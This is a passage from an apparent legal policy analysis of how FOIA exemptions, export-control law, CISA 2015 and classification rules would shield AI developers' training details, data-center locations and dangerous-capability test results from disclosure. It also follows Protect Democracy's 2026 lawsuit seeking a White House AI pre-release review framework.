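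Protected information and the identity of the company that submitted it are exempt from FOIA. If a company submits information in good faith, nobody may use it directly against the company in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may use or disclose protected information only for the purposes of the Act, with exceptions for criminal investigations and for Congress. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces up to a year in prison, a fine and the loss of their job.

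To get this protection, a company has to send the information to DHS with a written statement that it expects protection under the Act. The Commerce Department is not a covered agency, so a report to CAISI doesn't qualify. If a developer sends the same assessment to both departments, a requester can ask the Commerce Department for its copy, which would have only the general protections.

The company must also submit the information voluntarily, which under the Act's definition means only that DHS did not use a legal power to compel the submission. A submission made out of fear of export controls would therefore still count as voluntary, since even a real threat from the Commerce Department is not an exercise of DHS's powers. But the Act excludes information that an agency relies on for licensing or permitting decisions. Critics already call the White House's review of new models a licensing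 system in practice, and a requester could make the same argument. The government would answer that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing.

It is also uncertain how much of an AI company's work counts as critical infrastructure. A report on how well a large data center could withstand sabotage would probably qualify for protection, especially if hospitals or banks depend on the data center. A report on a chatbot's dangerous answers probably would not, unless the answers could help someone attack infrastructure.

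Information protected under the Act can still be obtained from other sources. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), a California county refused to release its digital land map because it had submitted the map to DHS. The state appeals court held that the federal protection binds those who receive such information from the government, not the organization that submitted it, so the county had to release its own copy.

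### Research agreements with CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. Federal laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Each side contributes staff, equipment or other resources, and the company may contribute money, but the government does not pay the company. The confidentiality clause in the law on these agreements, 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), sets separate rules for information the company supplies and information the research produces.

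The clause forbids the government to release any trade secrets or confidential commercial information, as Exemption 4 defines them, that it obtains from a company that partners with it in research. The clause covers no more than Exemption 4 does, but it requires the agency to withhold that information, whereas Exemption 4 only permits it to. This duty doesn't depend on the Trade Secrets Act. Because the clause forbids disclosure in specific terms and gives officials no choice, it should also satisfy Exemption 3.

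The rule on research results is more useful, because Exemption 4 may not cover what CAISI's own staff discover when they test a model. Under the CRADA law, the laboratory's director may protect results for up to five years, including by exempting them from FOIA, if they would have been confidential commercial information had a company supplied them. Findings from testing an unreleased model would often meet that condition. However, the director does not have to grant this protection, and a company cannot extend it beyond five years.

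It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements count as CRADAs. NIST called the first two memoranda of understanding when it announced them in August 2024. In 2023, it had told organizations that they would have to sign a CRADA to join its separate AI safety consortium. The testing agreements may still qualify, because the law defines a CRADA as "any agreement" with certain features, and joint testing with staff and equipment from both sides has most of them. A requester could respond that NIST required a CRADA for the consortium and chose not to use one for testing.

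A developer can avoid the dispute by asking CAISI to cite the statute in the agreement and commit to the five years of protection. The White House's framework raises the same issue because its assessments may build on CAISI's work (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The framework's nondisclosure terms would also need a statutory basis to override FOIA. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* advises developers to insist on legal and technical assurances before they make a model available.

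### Export licence files

Companies that apply for export licences have one of the clearest confidentiality protections in federal law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)) requires the Commerce Department to withhold information "submitted or obtained in connection with" a licence application, a reporting requirement, an enforcement activity or other operations under the Act. The protection covers the application, the licence, the department's decisions on applications and its answers to companies that ask whether a product needs a licence.

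The clause is based on the 1979 provision on licence applications that the Ninth Circuit accepted in *Lessner*. Congress widened the coverage in 2018 and cited Exemption 3 directly, so the clause avoids the doubt that still surrounds section 705(d). A federal court upheld the department's use of the clause again in April 2026, in *Husch Blackwell v. Commerce*. Unlike the DPA and CISA 2015, the 2018 Act does not expire.

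Suppose a cloud company applies to send 50,000 AI chips to a new data center abroad. Its application would name the customer, the site and the intended use, and BIS might attach security conditions to the licence. A requester could argue that those conditions fall outside Exemption 4 because BIS wrote them rather than obtaining them from a person. The licence clause covers the licence as well as the application, so that argument is irrelevant.

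The Secretary of Commerce may release the protected information after determining that release is in the national interest. The protection also doesn't keep licence files from Congress. The chair or the senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction may ask for them, which gives the minority party a power it usually lacks. The committee may not publish confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. BIS also exchanges licensing information with other agencies that enforce export controls.

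The clause can give a developer's information more protection when the government acts against the developer than when the developer cooperates voluntarily. BIS applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, and lifted them on June 30. If the controls rested on the 2018 Act, anything Anthropic told BIS about the models in those 18 days was probably "obtained in connection with" operations under the Act, and BIS would have to withhold it. If Anthropic had reported the same facts voluntarily to CAISI, their protection would depend on Exemption 4.

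### Classification

Exemption 1 covers records that an executive order allows agencies to keep secret for national defense or foreign policy, if the records are "in fact properly classified" under that order. The main order is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. It has four basic conditions:

- an official with the power to classify has made the decision;
- the government owns, produced or controls the information;
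- the information falls into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security;
- the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Judges rarely overrule agencies on the last point. In *Larson v. Department of State* (2009), the D.C. Circuit said that courts should accept an agency's explanation if it is reasonably detailed and logical, unless something in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith. Classification also limits access within the government to people who have a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the contents.

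Those rules make classification awkward for records that companies and agencies have to discuss. An engineer without a clearance could not read the government's classified assessment of a model she helped build. A developer's own files also do not become classified merely because it sends the government a copy. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so a training method valuable only to business rivals could not be classified.

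Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified process to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered by its voluntary framework. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this process with the European Union's AI Act, which publishes its criteria. The order does not say that the framework itself should be classified, and this became a central issue in the lawsuit over the framework's release.

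### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On August 3, 2026, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. According to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, the official added that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Four days later, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to BIS, the Treasury, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

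Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the complete text of the framework and the terms on which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE. For both programs, it also sought records identifying the companies involved or invited and the legal authority for each program. It asked the agencies to expedite the request, arguing that Congress would soon have to vote on CISA 2015 and that new models were already going through the review.

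ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In March, when it proposed its first FOIA rules, it had promised "the fullest possible disclosure" of its records. BIS and the Treasury missed FOIA's ten-day deadline for answering the request for faster processing, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued in Washington, D.C., on September 1 and asked for a preliminary injunction. It wanted the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to produce the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists supporting statements from several people, including Josh Becker, a California state senator. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*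 (2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also urged the White House to publish the framework.

The science office produced 132 pages in mid-September, almost entirely redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that the pages disclosed little beyond the names of two senior officials who took part in the discussions. In a joint report to the court on September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying "trusted partners", and the legal authority for both programs. Trusted partners are the organizations that may use a covered model before its general release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

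The agreement did not produce the documents. On October 30, ONCD sent Protect Democracy a letter and a Vaughn index on behalf of all four agencies. They had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account on a small site that reports on AI disputes, sets out what the index lists:

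| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24, 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a covered model early (emails and one Commerce Department letter) | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

For Exemption 3, the government relied on CISA 2015. No court appears to have ruled on any of these claims. If the dispute continues, the judge may read the records privately before deciding.

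### The framework text

If the framework is properly classified, Exemption 1 would be the government's strongest ground for withholding it. Protect Democracy can point to the official who called it unclassified on August 3, three days after the framework's date. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) also argues that under Executive Order 14409, only the benchmarking was meant to be classified. The government could answer that an anonymous official's remark to reporters does not bind it, and that the framework may repeat classified details from the benchmarking.

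If an official classified the document only after the FOIA request arrived, the 2009 order also requires the agency to decide document by document, with the agency head, the deputy or a designated senior official personally taking part or directing the work. The government would therefore need to prove when the document was classified.

The letter also states that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. Under the 2009 order, the standard is "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret information and "serious damage" for Secret, and the letter's phrase matches neither. This may be only careless drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level an official chose, and when.

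Even a valid classification may not cover all seven pages. The order requires officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. Protect Democracy has said it does not want the classified thresholds. The agencies could black those out and release the procedures, unless the procedures are classified too. If the document contains paragraphs marked unclassified, the agencies will have difficulty defending their claim that they cannot separate anything.

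The Exemption 3 claim looks weak. CISA 2015 protects threat indicators and defensive measures that others share with the government, but the framework is a policy document that the government wrote. A few sentences might describe a flaw that a company had reported, and the agencies could withhold those. But rules about who submits a model, for how long and on what terms do not describe a cyber threat. The Act also requires a defensive measure to be "applied to an information system", which fits a patch much better than a policy, though the government might argue that early review qualifies because it helps to find and repair flaws. Even a government policy that met the definition would not be something a company had shared.

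Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that a party suing the agency could not normally obtain. The letter relies on the privileges for communications with the President, deliberations before a decision, and legal advice. The deliberative privilege does not suit a finished policy, because the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that agencies cannot use it to hide the rules they actually apply. The D.C. Circuit followed this principle in *Public Citizen v. Office of Management and Budget* (2010), when it ordered the budget office to release parts of documents describing its settled practices.

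The government might reply that the July 31 document was a draft, but that would be hard to reconcile with the announcement that the administration had finished the framework on time. According to Protect Democracy, officials have also shared the framework with selected AI companies. If so, the agencies would struggle to show that it is a record within or between agencies, as Exemption 5 requires. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat letters between an agency and Native American tribes as internal because the tribes were seeking a benefit for themselves. AI companies likewise have their own interests in how the government reviews their products.

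The presidential privilege is harder to overcome because it can protect final documents as well as drafts. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), Judge Huvelle, a trial judge in Washington, ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid. President Obama had signed it, and officials had distributed it widely within the government. Huvelle reasoned that the privilege protects the President's confidential discussions with advisers, and she warned against governing by "secret law". The AI framework seems even further from a private discussion if officials wrote it for companies to follow. Huvelle's decision does not bind other judges, however, and a court could rule differently if the President's closest advisers had kept the framework largely to themselves.

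### The draft executive order

The government has a much better case for withholding the draft order. It dates from May 24, nine days before President Trump signed the final version, so it came before the decision. According to the index, it includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. Exemption 5 normally protects drafts and legal advice. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), the D.C. Circuit allowed the government to withhold an opinion from the same office because the FBI had not adopted it as its own policy.

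Protect Democracy could argue that the agencies adopted the advice when they launched the programs, but the D.C. Circuit requires an agency to have adopted a document's reasoning, and acting consistently with its conclusion isn't enough. Under the 2016 amendment to FOIA, the government must still explain how release would harm frank discussion, but comparing a draft with the final order could reveal which ideas the President's advisers rejected.

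The government listed the draft as the record covering the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If the search was complete, the agencies have no later document naming a statute that supports either program. That would help critics who say the programs have no basis in legislation, although a truly voluntary arrangement may not need much of one.

### The emails naming trusted partners

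The government says it is withholding the emails because it derived the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which companies had submitted to ONCD "for national security purposes". It gives this reason for three different exemptions, but the reason supports some better than others.

A customer list is not ordinarily a cyber threat indicator, because the fact that a bank or an electricity company uses a certain AI model does not reveal a flaw, an attack or an attacker. A list could qualify if it identified customers that hackers had already broken into, since the Act covers the actual or potential harm from an incident, but nothing in the government's stated reason suggests this. The government's best argument is probably that the partners use the models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, so a list of partners reveals where defensive measures are in place.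 But the Act protects the measure, not the names of its users. Congress protected the identity of submitters in the 2002 law on critical infrastructure, but did not include similar words in the FOIA clause of CISA 2015.

The stated purpose is a problem too, because CISA 2015 covers sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, which is narrower than national security. The Act's sunset should not affect this dispute, because the Act was in force on every date the index gives for the emails, and its sunset clause preserves protection for information that companies shared before an expiry.

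Exemption 4 is more promising for the government. Companies usually keep customer lists private, and such lists plainly concern trade. The judge in the execution drug case found in 2024 that even the identity of one party to a contract can be commercial information. ONCD received the lists for a security program with nondisclosure terms, so it can probably also show that it gave at least an implied assurance of confidentiality.

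The government wrote the emails, which makes the exemption harder to apply. It can still apply if the emails repeat information that companies supplied, or if a reader could work that information out from them. When an email tells a developer that 12 of its customers may use a new model, publishing the 12 names would reveal 12 of the developer's customers. But the email also discloses which customers the government approved, which no company supplied. Protect Democracy's main concern is favoritism in those approvals. The approvals are the government's own acts, like the contract terms that an agency had helped to set in a 2016 case, and the government did not obtain them from a person.

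A court could try to separate the two, for example by releasing the number of partners, the criteria and the conditions of access while keeping the names secret. It could not easily disclose which customers the government approved without revealing that they were customers, so the exemption probably protects those names, except for partners that have announced their early access themselves. Exemption 4 would also not cover any name that an agency added on its own initiative, because that name did not come from a developer's list.

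The government would also have to show foreseeable harm. A developer could say that rivals would use the list to approach its customers, which is the kind of commercial harm that courts accept. The danger that hackers would attack the partners to reach an unreleased model is arguably more serious, but it is mainly a security harm, so it supports the Exemption 1 claim better than the Exemption 4 claim.

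That claim also has a weakness, because the government sent these messages to AI labs. If the names were classified, every recipient needed a clearance, and officials should not have used ordinary email. The government might argue that individual names are harmless but a complete list would show which organizations hold an advanced cyber tool. The 2009 order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that could damage national security. That rule might justify withholding all 28 records together, but is less convincing for a single email about one or two partners.

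Sharing information with a few outsiders does not necessarily end its classification. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), the government had shown reconnaissance photographs of Bosnia to members of the United Nations Security Council. The D.C. Circuit still let the government withhold the photographs from the public because the diplomats had not been allowed to keep copies. The AI labs' situation differs because they received the emails themselves.

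The government may have overlooked a better argument for withholding the Commerce Department's letter. The index cites only CISA 2015 for Exemption 3. In June, BIS restored access to one of Anthropic's models for selected trusted partners, before it lifted the export controls altogether. If the letter is part of that episode, the export licence clause would probably cover all of it, including the department's decision. Agencies can usually add an exemption while a case is still before the trial court, so the government still has time to cite the clause.

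### Records missing from the index

According to Bot Mutiny, none of the 30 records sets out the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them and the program had been running since July. The agencies may have no written terms, may have explained the terms only in meetings, or may have searched too narrowly. FOIA requires a search reasonably calculated to find the requested records, and a requester can challenge the search separately from the exemptions.

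These terms matter to companies as well as to the public. A business deciding whether to report a flaw through GOLD EAGLE needs to know whether its report will count as sharing under CISA 2015, which agency will receive it and what happens if the Act lapses. The government cannot easily claim that the terms are a company's confidential information, since it would have written them and offered them to everyone who joined.

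## How training details, cluster locations and safety results would fare

Suppose an AI developer finishes a training run of 3 x 10^26 operations and describes it to the Commerce Department in a single document. The document explains how the company selected and ordered its training data, and mentions an approach that failed. It gives the address of the cluster, which has 120,000 chips in a rented building in Ohio. It also reports a test in which volunteers planned how to obtain a dangerous virus. Those who used the company's unreleased model did much better than those who had only a search engine. A newspaper requests the document under FOIA.

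The newspaper has little chance of getting the training methods and a fair chance of getting the cluster's address. Its chances of getting the safety test results depend mostly on who ran the test and what the company has already published. Whether the company submitted the document voluntarily or was required to matters less than one might expect.

### Compelled and voluntary filing

If BIS compels the company to submit the document through a survey under section 705 of the DPA, section 705(d) covers all of it. BIS would probably withhold it under FOIA Exemption 3, citing section 705(d), with Exemption 4 as a fallback.

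In the voluntary version, the company gives the same document to CAISI under a testing agreement. Section 705(d) doesn't apply, so CAISI would rely on Exemption 4 from the start. The Trade Secrets Act would forbid CAISI, like BIS, to release anything that Exemption 4 covers. If the agreement counts as a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the law on CRADAs would also restrict release.

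Since *Argus Leader*, Exemption 4 sets the same test for a BIS survey answer and a voluntary report to CAISI, so the bigger difference is in what officials may disclose on their own initiative. The Under Secretary who heads BIS can publish a survey answer under the national-defense exception in section 705(d), but nobody at CAISI has an equivalent power over a voluntary report. A company that worries more about disclosure by officials than about newspapers' FOIA requests might therefore be safer volunteering the information, as long as it trusts CAISI's contractors. Section 705(d) would not bind those contractors, and the Trade Secrets Act probably wouldn't either.

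The newspaper's choice of court matters too. A requester can sue in the district where it lives or has its main office, in the district where the records are, or in Washington, D.C. A Los Angeles newspaper could choose between the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit. In Washington, *Kreps* would probably defeat BIS's Exemption 3 claim. In California, BIS has a better argument for Exemption 3 under *Lessner*, but the Ninth Circuit's narrow reading of "commercial" makes Exemption 4 harder to prove. *Lessner* is irrelevant to a voluntary report, so California looks like the better place to sue for one.

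### Training details

The notes on method are the best-protected part of the document. The company uses its procedure for selecting and ordering data to make its product, so the procedure fits even the narrow definition of a trade secret that courts use under FOIA. The failed approach fits less well, because the company makes nothing with it. It should still count as commercial information, since it comes from developing a product for sale and would help a rival avoid the same mistake.

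The agency also needs evidence of secrecy. The Department of Justice advises that this normally means at least evidence about the industry's general practice, which is easy to find for AI training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data and training computation were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the one for Gemini 2.5.

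A company can also stop disclosing information it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 x 10^23 operations to train its model, but Wan and colleagues found that it no longer gave such a figure in 2025. The old number remains public, though the company could still claim that it keeps the figures for newer models private.

However, some leading developers have recently published details about their training and computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data. Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no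 more than 10^26 operations, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company divides its computing power among uses.

These disclosures cover totals and trends, not methods. They make it somewhat harder to argue that the 3 x 10^26 figure is a sensitive secret. Another company's openness does not end this developer's claim, because under *Argus Leader* the test is whether the owner keeps the information private. But the newspaper could use the disclosures to question whether releasing the figure would cause harm. If Anthropic can publish a ceiling for most of its models without obvious damage, the agency would have to explain what rivals could do with this developer's total. The agency might answer that rivals could estimate what the model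 cost and the price at which the company could afford to sell it.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A pending lawsuit concerns how much of a company's training data is really secret. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The law has no exception for trade secrets, and it lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and types of data points, the dates of collection and whether the developer used synthetic data.

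xAI sued on December 29, 2025. Its complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague. A day after suing, it posted a brief summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets.

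Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law on March 4, 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had described what AI companies in general might do, without alleging that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI also acknowledged in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal criticized these "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He found the free-speech claim stronger and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would prevail, as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires more than that.

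xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. The company contends that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California replies that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Its attorney general also calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", meaning factual information that helps customers choose a product, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Meanwhile the case in the trial court is on hold and developers must still publish their summaries.

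In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that a high-level summary of training data threatens real secrets. A company with a clever rule for filtering data could disclose that it filters data without revealing the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, say, food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of that interest.

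The outcome of xAI's case would not settle a FOIA dispute, because xAI has to show that its information is a trade secret, while Exemption 4 also covers confidential commercial information that is not a trade secret. But the case has two lessons for the invented filing. Anything the developer publishes to comply with California's law is no longer confidential, so the federal agency would have to release a sentence that repeats the public summary. And a statement that "training data is highly competitive" is unlikely to satisfy a judge, so the developer should name each technique and explain how it differs from what others do.

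With such a statement, the agency would very probably keep the methods secret in either version of the case. It would probably keep the total secret too, unless the developer had announced it. It might still have to release a general remark that the company filters its data.

### The cluster's address and chip count

Building a data center creates many public records. Local governments issue building permits, environmental regulators issue air permits for gas turbines and backup generators, and companies often announce the site themselves. Outsiders can sometimes see how much equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, and thermal images showed that 33 of them were hot. xAI has also publicized the number of chips there.

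In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI launched a public database of large AI data centers, which combines satellite images with permits and company announcements. The group estimates a site's power capacity partly from the cooling equipment visible in the satellite images. At launch, the database covered only a small part of the world's AI computing power, so many clusters may still be less exposed than Colossus.

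If the developer has announced the Ohio site, or a permit names the company and the address, the agency cannot call the location confidential. The D.C. Circuit said in *CNA* that a submitter cannot claim confidentiality for data that is already public. If the agency had compelled the submission, the wording of section 705(d) would cover the address, but the section could not stop the release unless it qualified under Exemption 3.

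The question is harder to decide when the building is known but the tenant is not. Companies sometimes apply for permits through subsidiaries with unrevealing names, and a landlord may have several customers. The secret is then which developer uses the building, and a satellite image would not reveal that.

An outside estimate of the chip count would also leave the developer's exact figure private. For example, a researcher's estimate of 100,000 to 150,000 chips does not match a record that gives 120,000. The estimate could still weaken the agency's claim that disclosure would cause harm, since rivals can already use it to make reasonable forecasts.

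The agency must also prove that the address and chip count are commercial, and the choice of court matters most on this issue. In California, the newspaper would argue that a developer's chips are just a resource, like Allied Universal's guards. The company could reply that it rents the building and buys the chips, so the record describes actual transactions. That argument would work well for a lease or an invoice, but less well for a chip count with no seller, price or date. A judge in Washington would probably be more receptive to the argument that production capacity is commercial in itself, although the D.C. Circuit has not decided whether that is true of computing clusters.

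The agency could also argue that a rival who knew the chip count and the dates of the run could estimate the total number of operations used in training. Suppose that each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and that the cluster averages 40 percent of its theoretical peak. The 120,000 chips would then perform 4.8 x 10^19 operations per second, or about 3 x 10^26 over a 72-day run. A similar argument succeeded for the lot numbers in the execution drug case, but it would not help here if the developer had already published the total.

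An announced address would almost certainly become public. The federal government would probably keep an unpublished chip count secret, but California might not. A voluntary filer could send any assessment of the building's weak points to the Department of Homeland Security instead of CAISI, to gain the protection of the 2002 law on critical infrastructure information.

### Why Exemptions 2 and 7(F) may not help

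The main concern about disclosing a cluster's address is sabotage rather than competition. Agencies could once use Exemption 2 to withhold unclassified information that could help an attacker. The exemption covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency", but after a D.C. Circuit decision in 1981, many courts also applied it to internal records that could help people break the law.

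The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). Glen Milner, who lived near a naval base in Washington State, had requested maps showing how far the damage from an explosion in the base's ammunition stores would reach. The Navy refused because the maps could help someone plan an attack. Justice Kagan, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that "personnel" refers to employment matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. The term therefore doesn't cover the Navy's maps or the address of a private company's cluster.

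Kagan suggested that the government could turn to other exemptions or ask Congress for help. Congress responded later that year with a law (10 U.S.C. 130e) that lets the Secretary of Defense withhold security information about the military's critical infrastructure. The law did not give the Commerce Department a similar power.

The alternatives Kagan mentioned included Exemption 7(F), which covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to endanger the life or physical safety of any individual". Courts have interpreted this danger broadly. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the agency that runs two dams on the Mexican border withhold maps of the areas that would flood if the dams failed. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015), a case about a plan for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, the same court accepted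 that the government need not identify in advance who would be in danger.

The harder condition to meet is that the record must have been compiled for law enforcement purposes. The D.C. Circuit reads this to include preventing crime and maintaining security, so the dam maps qualified. But the dams' operator was responsible for protecting them, whereas BIS does not guard private data centers. In the Federal Register, BIS justified its proposed AI reporting rule mainly by the need to assess whether American industry could supply the military with good models. That purpose is hard to describe as law enforcement, although BIS enforces export controls in its other work.

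In *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989), the Supreme Court held that documents gathered for a routine audit could qualify for Exemption 7 if investigators later compiled them for a criminal case. So Exemption 7(F) might apply if BIS passed the cluster record to officials investigating a plot against the building. A survey answer or a voluntary report to CAISI would probably not qualify on its own.

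The government could classify its own analysis of a cluster's weaknesses if its disclosure would do serious enough damage to national security, and then withhold it under Exemption 1. Classifying an address that appears on a building permit would be harder to justify.

### The safety test

In 2024, BIS wanted results like those from the test with the virus. Its Federal Register proposal mentioned tests of whether models could help outsiders make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through tools, or copy themselves.

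The newspaper might argue that the result concerns public safety, not commerce. This argument will probably fail in either court, because the result describes how a product performs, and both the D.C. Circuit and the Ninth Circuit have approved treating medical device safety data as commercial. The original medical device case may be distinguishable, however. The D.C. Circuit reasoned there that the data would help manufacturers get permission to sell their devices, and no federal law requires such permission for an AI model. A judge might find this distinction persuasive for a model built purely for research, but less so for one the company plans to sell.

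The newspaper has a better chance of showing that the results were not kept private, because developers often publish their test results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, reported that people using the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet on an exercise in planning to acquire biological weapons. If the developer in the example published a similar comparison, it could no longer claim that the main result was confidential.

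A system card leaves out a good deal, however. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose risk evaluations but give limited detail about their methods, often too little for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model may have seen the answers before. The developer could still protect the volunteers' plans, their transcripts with the model and the scoring guide. An agency would have to compare the filing with the card passage by passage and release what matches.

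Before the model's release, the developer can show that it restricts access to the result, but once the model is out, the card may have made much of the document public. The newspaper could then file a new request instead of litigating over the old one for years. A company that routinely publishes results at launch would do well to tell the agency so, so that nobody mistakes temporary secrecy for a promise to keep the results private forever.

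The agency may find it harder to prove harm than to prove secrecy. Rivals could learn from the test design, and the transcripts might reveal how the company's safeguards fail. Disclosing only that the model is dangerous would mostly damage the company's reputation. In its 1983 medical device decision, the D.C. Circuit indicated that embarrassing publicity was not the kind of competitive harm Exemption 4 was meant to prevent. In her 2024 ruling on execution drugs, however, Judge Friedrich accepted harassment and lost business as foreseeable harm. A developer would have a stronger argument if it relied on what competitors could copy.

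BIS's regulation on survey answers provides an express assurance of confidentiality for the compelled version, and the testing agreement should provide one for the voluntary version. In both cases the company could probably keep unpublished details secret, though this is less certain than for its training methods.

### Results that CAISI produces

The answer changes if CAISI runs the virus test itself. Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person", but here the developer gives CAISI access to the model, and CAISI produces the results. The test looks more like the government's hearing aid tests, which were not protected, than its raisin inspections, which were, because CAISI's staff choose the questions, recruit the volunteers and score the answers. CAISI could still withhold any part of the report that describes safeguards the developer explained in confidence.

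CAISI's past publications could also undermine any implied promise of secrecy. Its predecessor and the British testing institute published results of their joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2024, and CAISI published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025. A developer that wants CAISI's findings kept secret should therefore get an express promise.

Even then, CAISI would need a FOIA exemption. The strongest would be the five-year protection that the law on research agreements gives to results. Without it, CAISI might have no good ground for withholding its own unclassified conclusion that a model can help someone obtain a virus.

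The most dangerous records are transcripts in which the model explains how to make or use weapons of mass destruction. If CAISI produced the transcripts, FOIA Exemption 4 may not apply, *Milner* rules out Exemption 2, and Exemption 7(F) would require a law enforcement purpose. The obvious solution is to classify them. The 2009 executive order on classification expressly allows officials to classify information about the development, production or use of such weapons, although doing so would limit who at the company could read the transcripts.

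### Whether the public should see danger findings

People outside a company may need to know that its model is dangerous so they can protect themselves. A hospital system could prepare for new risks, a customer could choose another product, and independent scientists could check the company's conclusion. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a page about its brief supporting openness in the California case, argues that large technology companies control access to information about systems the public increasingly depends on.

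On safety tests, Hattingh (2025) argues in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that under general business law, even the fact that a company has achieved a certain capability can be a trade secret, so companies have an incentive to claim protection for whatever they would prefer not to reveal. He proposes that state transparency laws forbid trade secret redactions when the information is necessary to reasonably inform the public about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general could challenge a company's redactions, and details whose disclosure would endanger public safety could remain secret.

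The argument against publishing the finding is weaker than the argument against publishing the details behind it. Someone could learn how to obtain the virus from a transcript, but would learn much less from a statement that the model gives substantial help. A would-be attacker might still learn which model to try. Publication could also lead developers to give CAISI less access, although they would still have to answer a BIS survey.

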